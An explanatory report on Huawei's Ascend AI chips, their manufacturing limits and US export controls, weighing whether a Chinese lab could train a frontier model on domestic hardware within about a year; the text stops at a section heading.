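# Huawei's Ascend chips and whether a Chinese lab can train a frontier AI model within about a year

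## The question, the companies and the terms

In June 2026 Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI, wrote on X that a Chinese model equal to Claude Fable 5, the new flagship model of the US company Anthropic, would "probably" arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long". *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reported his reply as a forecast that such a model would arrive before the end of 2026.

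The posts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* were a few words each and did not specify what would count as an equal or whose chips would train it. The chips matter because, since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for AI models. The American company Nvidia supplies most of the world's accelerators. China's main domestic alternative is the Ascend line from Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company. Ascend chips are slower than Nvidia's best, and Huawei can make far fewer of them. Many Chinese labs still use whatever Nvidia hardware they can buy or rent.

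### Three readings of the question

"Can a Chinese lab train a frontier model within about a year?" can mean at least three things. One is whether a lab can match a fixed target, a named US model that is already out, such as Fable 5. Another is whether it can match a moving target, whichever US model is best on the day of the comparison. A third is whether it can manage all-domestic training, which means doing the main part of the training wholly on Chinese chips, whatever the target.

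Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, counts as a frontier model depends on how "frontier" is defined. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a composite of several benchmarks. The model therefore counts as frontier if the frontier is fixed at GPT-6 Astra and measured by that index.

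Against the moving target it is no. By late November OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ran the new releases on 206 difficult tasks from eleven fields, among them chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best model from any other lab, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, reached 10.9%, which puts every Chinese model on the leaderboard below that. (GDPx and the Intelligence Index are different tests, so the two results can't tell us how much ground Moonshot lost in a month.)

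K3.1 Pro was not trained entirely on Chinese chips either. It is a further-tuned version of Kimi K3, released in July, which Moonshot trained on about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web. The parties disagree about which Nvidia chips these were. People close to Moonshot said they were H200s, Alibaba denied it, and the US official Michael Kratsios said they came from the newer Blackwell family, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*.

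Even with a fixed target, whether a model "matches" it depends on the test. When K3 came out, it beat Fable 5 by 1,679 points to 1,631 on a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) based on human preferences. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it got about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. The Decoder reported both results. Tang's forecast therefore arguably came true within a month for front-end coding, but not for mathematics. The older target, Opus 4.8, was easier to match. K3 finished ahead of that model, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader ranking of text answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

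How the question is read can almost settle a forecast by itself. The research group Epoch AI found, in data through early 2026, that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For as long as that lag persists, a forecast that China will match an already released US model within a year will usually be right, while a forecast that it will match the best US model available a year from now will be wrong.

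Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, increases the difference between the two readings. A lab can distil only from a model it can query, so the technique helps it catch up with models already released but does much less to help it surpass them.

### The companies

Huawei designs the Ascend chips but relies on others for much of the manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), produces the processor silicon. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is building up output of the fast memory that sits beside it. Nvidia designs its own chips, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactures them. The two supply chains have overlapped. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's roadmap notes that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. A model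 that a lab trains on "Chinese chips" may therefore still depend partly on foreign-made components.

Seven labs come up repeatedly:

- DeepSeek is a subsidiary of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released its V4 model in April 2026 and plans to train V5 on Ascend, according to a Chinese press report that TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed.
- Zhipu, which also goes by Z.ai, makes the GLM models. GLM-5.2 was the new release behind Tang's exchange with Musk.
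- Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, makes Kimi. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan.
- MiniMax released its M4 model on 6 December 2026. Its founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint, Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, reported.
- Meituan is a food-delivery company. It says that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*.
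- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and rents computing to others, Moonshot included. In July it ranked its own Qwen3.8 second only to Fable 5, as Feng (2026), in *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*, reported.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models.

### The chip and its units

An AI chip has two main parts, the logic die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic die is a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. HBM is a stack of memory dies that sits right beside the logic die and feeds it data through thousands of very short wires. The package is the finished device, which holds these parts in one housing and can include several logic dies and HBM stacks. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks. People use "chip" for both the die and the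 package, so a production count can be wrong by a factor of two.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOPS measures speed in operations per second, and one PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second. A chip's speed depends on the number format. FP16 uses 16 bits for each number, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but lets the chip process them faster. Huawei's Ascend 950, for example, reaches 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Because a manufacturer can double its headline figure by quoting the shorter format, comparisons are valid only between speeds in the same format.

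Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. A chip with half the H100's peak arithmetic speed counts as half an H100. Epoch AI uses this unit but acknowledges that it measures only theoretical performance, since it ignores memory, the network and software. Huawei's software layer, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Epoch thinks the unit probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips.

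Model sizes need similar caution. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Most large Chinese models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many small subnetworks ("experts") and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few. The parameters a token passes through are the active ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but each token uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Having fewer active parameters reduces the arithmetic per token, but the model still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters.

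### How a lab makes a model, and what each stage strains

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computing. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). Because the text already exists, the chips can process huge batches of it at once, so arithmetic speed is the first limit.

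The second is the network, because a frontier run takes tens of thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results. Moonshot split K2's layers into 16 consecutive groups and divided the experts 16 ways, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). One copy of the model therefore spanned 256 chips, and further copies processed other text in parallel. Every token moves between chips several times as the model processes it, and the copies must regularly combine their updates. If the network is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle and the chips run well below the peak speed on their data sheet.

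Inference, running the finished model for users, has a different bottleneck. Reading the user's prompt resembles pre-training because all the tokens are available at the start, but the model writes its answer one token at a time and must fetch its active parameters from memory for each one. An H100 does about 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so it can do roughly 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. An FP8 parameter occupies one byte, and each token needs only two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. The chip would therefore have to use each parameter it fetches for about 300 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. With fewer tokens, memory bandwidth limits the speed and extra FLOPS don't help.

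Mixture-of-experts models make this harder. In K3, each expert processes on average only one token in 56, so filling every expert to that level would take about 17,000 simultaneous tokens. K3 also takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model must be split across at least 35 of them, and performance again depends on the network connecting them.

Post-training comes between pre-training and inference. The lab tunes the pre-trained model on selected examples and then, increasingly, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. This combines inference, which produces the attempts, with training on the results. For K2, Moonshot alternated between the two on the same machines and could send a full set of updated parameters around the cluster in under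 30 seconds. Post-training can therefore strain memory bandwidth, arithmetic and network in turn.

"Trained on Ascend" is ambiguous because it may refer to post-training alone. Labs have tended to use Chinese chips for the later stages of the process first. In June, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with the far more complex work of training. Two weeks later, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, found that a growing number of labs were experimenting with moving earlier phases of training onto domestic chips.

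### US export controls to the end of 2025

US controls first targeted Huawei and the machines that make advanced chips. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld licences for selling China extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. This was meant to keep Chinese foundries off the newest process nodes, the successive generations of manufacturing that fit more transistors into the same area. In 2020 a US rule cut Huawei off from TSMC to stop it from having its own designs made abroad, which left it dependent on SMIC.

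The US controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded two thresholds, for total processing power and for the speed of the links between chips. The same package restricted American tools and expertise for advanced chipmaking in China. Officials expected Chinese buyers to be left with Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. They also assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that fit under the thresholds.

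Nvidia blew fuses in its existing A100 to slow the links between chips without reducing its computing speed, and sold the result as the A800. It then lightly re-engineered the H100 to make the H800. Nvidia could legally sell both in China for about a year, during which its sales there exceeded $9 billion (not all of it from AI chips). DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power for the same results, a figure that CSIS attributes to using the H800 instead of the H100.

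In October 2023 the US government changed the thresholds to block the A800, the H800 and comparable chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which kept fast memory but gave up most of the arithmetic speed. This made it poor for pre-training but rather good for inference.

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted HBM as a standalone product, along with more chipmaking tools. The rule was meant to deny Chinese accelerator designers, especially Huawei, the memory they could not yet get in China. The leading suppliers were SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. This measure affects Ascend most directly, because a finished logic die is of little use without enough memory.

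Policy in 2025 was less consistent. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April, which in effect halted sales, then reversed that policy in the summer. In December it announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a stronger chip than any Nvidia had been allowed to sell there since 2023, but Chinese firms have since obtained it only in limited quantities. Blackwell chips remained barred from sale to China. Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad, though a US rule of November 2026 restricted this. US officials say that Moonshot rented foreign capacity and also bought Blackwell systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

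## What each Ascend chip can do

Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, but its memory is slightly faster.

The table gives peak speeds by number format. The speeds and memory figures for the 960 and 970 are targets from September 2025, while the launch dates are the ones Huawei gave a year later.

| Chip | Logic dies | Process | Peak speed (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Shipping date |
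|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 of about 665 mm² | 7 nm class | FP16: about 0.4 | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s | by 2024 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 of about 665 mm² | 7 nm class | FP16: about 0.8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | early 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 of about 400 mm² | SMIC N+3 | FP8: 1; FP4: 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Q1 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 of about 400 mm² | SMIC N+3 | FP8: 1; FP4: 2 | 144 GB or 96 GB | 4 TB/s | Q4 2026 |
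| Ascend 960 | undisclosed | SMIC N+3 | FP8: 2; FP4: 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | DT: Q1 2027; PR: Q3 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | undisclosed | probably SMIC N+4 | FP8: 4; FP4: 8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 2028 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | TSMC 4 nm class | FP16: 1; FP8: 2 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2 | TSMC 4 nm class | FP8: 4.5; FP4: 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | TSMC N3P | FP4: 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | second half of 2026 |

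Most of the Huawei chip speeds come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. The die sizes and manufacturing processes come from Epoch AI, the 910C's memory from Tom's Hardware, and the memory planned for the 960 and 970 from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

The 910C and 910B rows are partly inferred. Xu said that 384 910Cs deliver 300 PFLOPS, or 0.78 each, without naming the number format. The 910C has no FP8 mode, so the figure is presumably for FP16. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), the 910C is two 910Bs in one package, so the 910B row lists half the 910C's speed and bandwidth.

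### Arithmetic and memory against Nvidia's

The 950DT reaches 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and the H100 reaches 1.98, which is where "half an H100" comes from. The gap to newer Nvidia chips is much wider. The B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, reaches 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, 6.75 times the 950's 2.

That last ratio holds only for FP4. In FP8 the gap is about 4.5-fold, because the B300 runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, while the 950 runs it only twice as fast. FP8 is probably the better comparison for pre-training, since Xu presented the 4-bit formats mainly as a way to speed up inference.

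Part of the gap comes from chip area and transistor density. The B300 has two logic dies of about 850 mm² each, close to the largest that chipmaking machines can print, which gives it roughly twice the logic area of a 950. Nvidia's chips also have more transistors in each square millimetre. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to build up its finest patterns in several passes. Its N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits 224 million. Epoch AI attributes the rest of the gap to the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed, the power budget and the paths that carry data around the chip.

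The 950DT is closer to the B300 in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. It reads 4 terabytes per second, half the B300's 8. It can do 250 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units stay busy if it uses each parameter it reads for about 125 tokens, compared with about 300 on the H100. When a model is generating text and memory bandwidth limits its speed, a 950DT could in principle do half the work of a B300. The arithmetic gap matters more in pre-training, which processes huge batches.

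The newer 950 is not clearly faster than the 910C in raw arithmetic. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents using FP8, but falls back on FP16 for the 910C, which gives 0.79 of an H100 for the 910C and only 0.51 for the 950. The 950 may offer no gain to a lab that needs FP16 throughout, but a lab that can train in FP8 would get 1 PFLOPS per chip, compared with 0.78 PFLOPS in FP16 on the 910C.

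Huawei used some of the 950's silicon to make the chip easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips used SIMD, in which one instruction acts on a whole row of numbers. This is efficient, but it handles irregular data badly and doesn't fit software written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 adds SIMT, in which many small threads run the same program on separate pieces of data. Nvidia's CUDA uses the same model, so moving CUDA code to the 950 should take less rewriting. The 950 can also fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes, down from 512, which wastes less bandwidth when a program's data is scattered.

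The 950DT's lower price narrows the arithmetic gap somewhat. Epoch AI assumed $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, and the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If $20,000 was the old price, the chip now costs about $32,000, and the B300 offers 5.4 times as much FP4 speed and 1.6 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar.

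### Why Huawei made the dies smaller

The 910C has about 1,330 mm² of logic silicon. The 950, its intended successor, has about 800 mm², or 40% less. Huawei likely reduced the area to improve yield.

A factory prints many dies on one round wafer of silicon, and defects land on the wafer more or less at random. If a single defect ruins a die, the share of dies that escape is

yield = exp(−D × A)

where D is the average number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Because the area sits in the exponent, doubling it squares the yield: a die size that yields 50% becomes one that yields 25%.

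Epoch AI works an example from the Kirin 9020, a Huawei smartphone chip with an area of 137 mm², and assumes that 70% of these dies work. That implies D = −ln(0.70) / 137, or about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. The same defect density gives:

- for a 665 mm² die, exp(−0.0026 × 665), or about 18%
- for a 400 mm² die, exp(−0.0026 × 400), or about 35%

The smaller dies save more silicon than you would expect from these percentages alone, because each die also takes up less of the wafer. At an 18% yield, the factory processes about 3,800 mm² of silicon for every good 665 mm² die. A good 400 mm² die takes about 1,100 mm², which is 70% less.

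These yields are estimates based on an assumed 70% yield for a phone chip, not SMIC measurements. The results are sensitive to that assumption. If the phone chip's yield were 80%, the larger die would yield 34% and the smaller one 52%. The formula also leaves out the common practice of switching off a damaged section of a die and selling the rest. Whatever the phone chip's yield, a smaller die yields better at the same defect density, and its advantage grows as defect density rises.

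This also helps explain why Huawei could use larger dies in 2025. It was still using TSMC silicon, having obtained roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo. If TSMC's process had 0.001 defects per square millimetre (a figure chosen only for illustration), a 665 mm² die would yield 51%. For the 950, Huawei depends much more heavily on SMIC.

Using two 400 mm² dies wastes less silicon than using one 800 mm² die, though the two must be connected. The factory can test the smaller dies before assembly and pair only the good ones, so a defect wastes 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800. On Epoch's assumption, 35% of the 400 mm² dies would work, compared with about 12% of the 800 mm² dies. Without testing, pairing the smaller dies at random would give no better yield, since both would work only about 12% of the time (35% of 35%).

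### Why the 950 comes in two versions

Huawei puts the same pair of logic dies into two packages with different memory, the 950PR and the 950DT. Xu described the 950PR as a chip for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer.

The 950PR suits prefill, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. Its memory runs at only 1.6 terabytes per second, half the speed of the 910C's, but the chip can do about 625 FP8 operations per byte fetched, close to the H100's 600. Most of its arithmetic capacity would sit idle during decode. Splitting the product line lets Huawei reserve its scarce HBM for the chip that benefits from it.

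It's unclear what kind of memory the 950PR uses, because Huawei has given few details about how it produces its in-house memory. Xu called it HiBL 1.0 and described it as a low-cost type of HBM that Huawei had developed itself. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM, and the bandwidth looks more like that of LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones and laptops. A design without HBM wouldn't be unusual, since Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses graphics memory instead and has the same FP4 speed and bandwidth as the 950PR.

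The 950DT comes in 96 GB and 144 GB versions. Both have four stacks of HBM and 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, but the 96 GB version probably uses stacks of eight memory layers, while the 144 GB version uses twelve. Epoch AI assumes that the chips shipping in 2026 are the 96 GB version, because eight-layer stacks better match what CXMT can make. Holding Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would take 20 of the 144 GB chips or 30 of the 96 GB chips, not counting memory for the data being processed.

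The 950DT is the version that matters most for all-domestic training. A shipment figure for the "Ascend 950" that combines both versions could greatly overstate how many chips are suitable for pre-training.

### The roadmap since September 2026

On 17 September 2026, at the annual Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai, rotating chairman David Wang announced that the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The previous year's roadmap had a single Ascend 960 launching in the fourth quarter of 2027. The DT is therefore due three quarters earlier than planned, and the PR one quarter earlier (董, *华为全联接大会*, 2026). Huawei now plans to launch the DT, the chip for training, before the PR, reversing the order of the 950 generation.

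杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*, reported that a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s will deliver 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) in FP8 and hold up to one petabyte of HBM. That is about 2 PFLOPS per chip, the same as planned in 2025. Each chip would have about 250 GB of HBM, slightly less than planned unless the petabyte figure is rounded.

FP4 speed may have changed more. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's FP4 speed is double what had been expected. If the expectation was the 4 PFLOPS in the 2025 roadmap, the chip would reach 8 PFLOPS. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) also suggests a doubling. It gives up to 120 EFLOPS for a cluster of 15,488 chips, while Xu's plan for a cluster of that size was 60 EFLOPS in FP4. However, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that some of the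 conference's numbers still need to be confirmed by a datasheet.

Epoch AI wrote its study of the roadmap before the conference, and parts of its timetable are now out of date. It expected the first Atlas 960 SuperPoD, the large system built from 960s, in the fourth quarter of 2027. Huawei now plans an air-cooled version for the third quarter and a liquid-cooled one for the fourth. Epoch also expected the Atlas 950 SuperPoD in the fourth quarter of 2026, but by mid-September Huawei was describing it as in commercial use at scale, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026).

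The new dates also weaken one of Epoch's main results, that Nvidia's lead per chip would widen to about 17.5-fold in 2027. That figure matches Rubin's 35 PFLOPS in FP4 divided by the 950's 2 PFLOPS. Rubin's lead would be just under ninefold against a 960DT with 4 PFLOPS, and a little over fourfold against a 960PR with 8. Epoch's later dates still look right, since *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Huawei plans the Ascend 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029.

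The 950PR gives some reason to trust Huawei's launch dates. Huawei had promised the chip for the first quarter of 2026 and presented it on 20 March, inside an accelerator card called the Atlas 350. But the card delivers 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, 22% below the 2 PFLOPS announced for the chip, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). Huawei advertised this as 2.8 times the performance of Nvidia's H20, but the H20 has no FP4 mode, so the comparison must be between different number formats.

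Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, and the move to N+4 for the 970 should add only about 20% to transistor density. Most of the 960's doubled speed would then have to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Larger dies bring back the yield problem. More dies make assembly harder, and a failed package wastes everything inside it, including the HBM. To the extent that the extra speed comes from more silicon, Huawei gets proportionally fewer chips from each wafer, and China's total computing power doesn't grow.

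The 960DT's earlier launch helps less than it seems to for a model due by the end of 2027, because the Atlas 960 systems arrive only in the second half of that year and a lab needs months for pre-training and more for post-training. Unless Huawei delivers large numbers of 960DTs in some other form soon after launch, a lab that trains on Ascend by then will have to rely mostly on the 950DT and the 910C.

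### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan to make up for SMIC's low transistor density is to stack logic dies. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit across two dies, places one on top of the other, and joins them directly through tiny copper pads. The transistors are no smaller, but twice as many can fit in the same area of the package. Some signals also travel a short distance between the dies instead of crossing one, which saves time and power. Huawei wants to use LogicFolding to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

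Huawei is starting with phones. For its folded 2026 Kirin chip, it reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 41% less power and a 13% higher top clock speed. The power and clock speed figures come from different settings, so a phone can't get both improvements at once.

An Ascend chip is far harder to fold than a phone chip. A phone chip gives off perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend hundreds, and in a stack that heat has to escape through another layer of logic. Stacking also lowers yield. If 70% of Kirin dies work, as Epoch AI assumes, about half of two-die stacks would work. For 800 mm² dies, the share falls to between 1% and 2%, before counting bonding failures. Testing the dies first makes the side-by-side design workable, but it doesn't help when the factory bonds whole wafers together before cutting them up, and Epoch considers wafer-to-wafer bonding machines the tools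 LogicFolding depends on most.

Huawei therefore plans several generations of folded phone chips before its first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030. Nvidia expects to stack logic two years earlier, in its Feynman generation, on a denser TSMC process. Even if Huawei brought the technique forward two generations, to the Ascend 970, that chip would arrive in 2028, too late for any model a Chinese lab trains in the next twelve months.

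## How many Ascend chips can be made

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Each Ascend is also much slower, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Memory is the main obstacle to making more, but advanced processor silicon is also in shorter supply than some analysts predicted in 2025. Huawei's statements from autumn 2026 suggest that customers will have received well under 1.5 million chips by the end of the year.

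### From wafer to package

An Ascend chip with HBM is made from two kinds of wafer. A foundry prints the logic dies on one, and a memory maker prints DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on the other. The memory maker then makes HBM by drilling vertical connections through the DRAM dies, thinning the dies and stacking them. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a layer of very fine wiring.

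A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 140 of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² logic dies. Epoch's phone-chip assumption implies a 35% yield, so about 50 of those dies work, enough for 25 chips at two dies each. Epoch also assumes that one package in five fails, which leaves 20 finished chips per wafer.

Stacking lowers memory yields. If one bad layer ruins a stack and each layer has an 85% chance of surviving, an eight-layer stack works 27% of the time and a twelve-layer stack 14%. This is one reason to expect the first 950DTs to be the 96 GB version.

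Epoch assumes five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. Wafers started after July therefore count towards the next year's chips, so a memory line that opens in the autumn doesn't add to chip output until the following year.

### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

In 2024 and 2025, Huawei relied largely on dies from Taiwan. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so this stock was enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by about June 2026.

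They also expected SMIC to have replaced it by then. Their estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, which they called conservative, was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei was also building its own plants. According to a Financial Times report relayed by TrendForce (2025), one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips was due to start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026, and the three together could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time.

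A later figure, published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in February 2026, is much lower. It put China's entire output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years (Reuters, *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports*, 2026). The two figures may not cover quite the same processes, and installed capacity can be much higher than output. SMIC warned early in 2026 that equipment it had already bought might not become full production capacity that year (Newswav, *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*).

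Which figure is right matters a great deal for Ascend. Epoch's 2026 estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need about 4,500 wafers a month at 20 chips per wafer. It also includes 430,000 of the older 910C, whose dies are larger and yield worse. If SMIC had to make all of those dies too, they would take about 6,000 more wafers a month at the 18% yield worked out earlier. The total, about 10,500, is under a fifth of the 60,000 wafers that Patel and colleagues forecast but more than half of Nikkei's 20,000. Huawei's phone chips need the same production lines.

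Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged on 29 September 2026 that China's advanced chipmaking capacity could not keep up with fast-growing demand, although it was broadly enough for Huawei's planned phone shipments (金角财经, 2026, *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*). The supply of logic chips may therefore limit Ascend production sooner than the forecasts of 2025 implied.

### The foreign memory stockpile

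The December 2024 US controls on HBM required full compliance about four weeks after they were announced. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million stacks in total, and that all suppliers together provided 13 million. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million was enough for about 1.6 million chips if none failed in packaging.

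Epoch AI works out how much of this was left at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It then built about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each. The working chips contain 6.1 million stacks.
- With one package in five failing, Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks to make them.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same packaging losses.

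Huawei would have lost about 1.5 million stacks to packaging failures, more than half the number it had left. Huawei's 80% share of the stacks and the 80% packaging yield are both assumptions, and small changes in them would greatly change the number left. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, it would have had only 1.5 million left.

Epoch raises the estimate from 280,000 to 430,000 because it thinks some of the 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled HBM, leaving more of the stockpile unused. It infers the amount from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of diverting HBM to China. Epoch calls this part of the estimate highly speculative.

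Either way, the stockpile helps only once, and Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up the last of it in 2026. Most of the stacks are also HBM2E, an older generation of memory that is too slow and has too little capacity for the 950DT. By late August, the 910C had sold out in China, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026).

### HBM production at CXMT

CXMT was making very little HBM at the start of 2026. In late summer, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that earned foreign suppliers most of their HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, a trial run before a process is fully proven, and said mass production could start in 2027.

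Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published at the end of October, gave the most detailed account. Citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, it reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. CXMT's yield was only 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so it has to process 2.3 to 3.5 times as many dies as SK Hynix for the same usable output.

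CXMT's memory may also be too slow. In testing, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, one of the people told Reuters. The 950DT needs 1 terabyte per second from each of its four memory stacks to reach its advertised 4 terabytes per second, but standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8 per stack. Unless CXMT's memory gets faster, some 950DTs could ship with less bandwidth than Huawei has promised.

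Prices show how scarce this memory is. Huawei's indicated price for a 950DT card had risen above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) by September, 20% to 50% more than two months before, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That is close to the $40,000 that Epoch assumed for a B300, which has 4.5 times the 950DT's FP8 speed. The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT but costs a little over 80,000 yuan, so most of the roughly $25,000 difference probably reflects the memory and what buyers will pay for it.

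### Epoch's estimate for 2026

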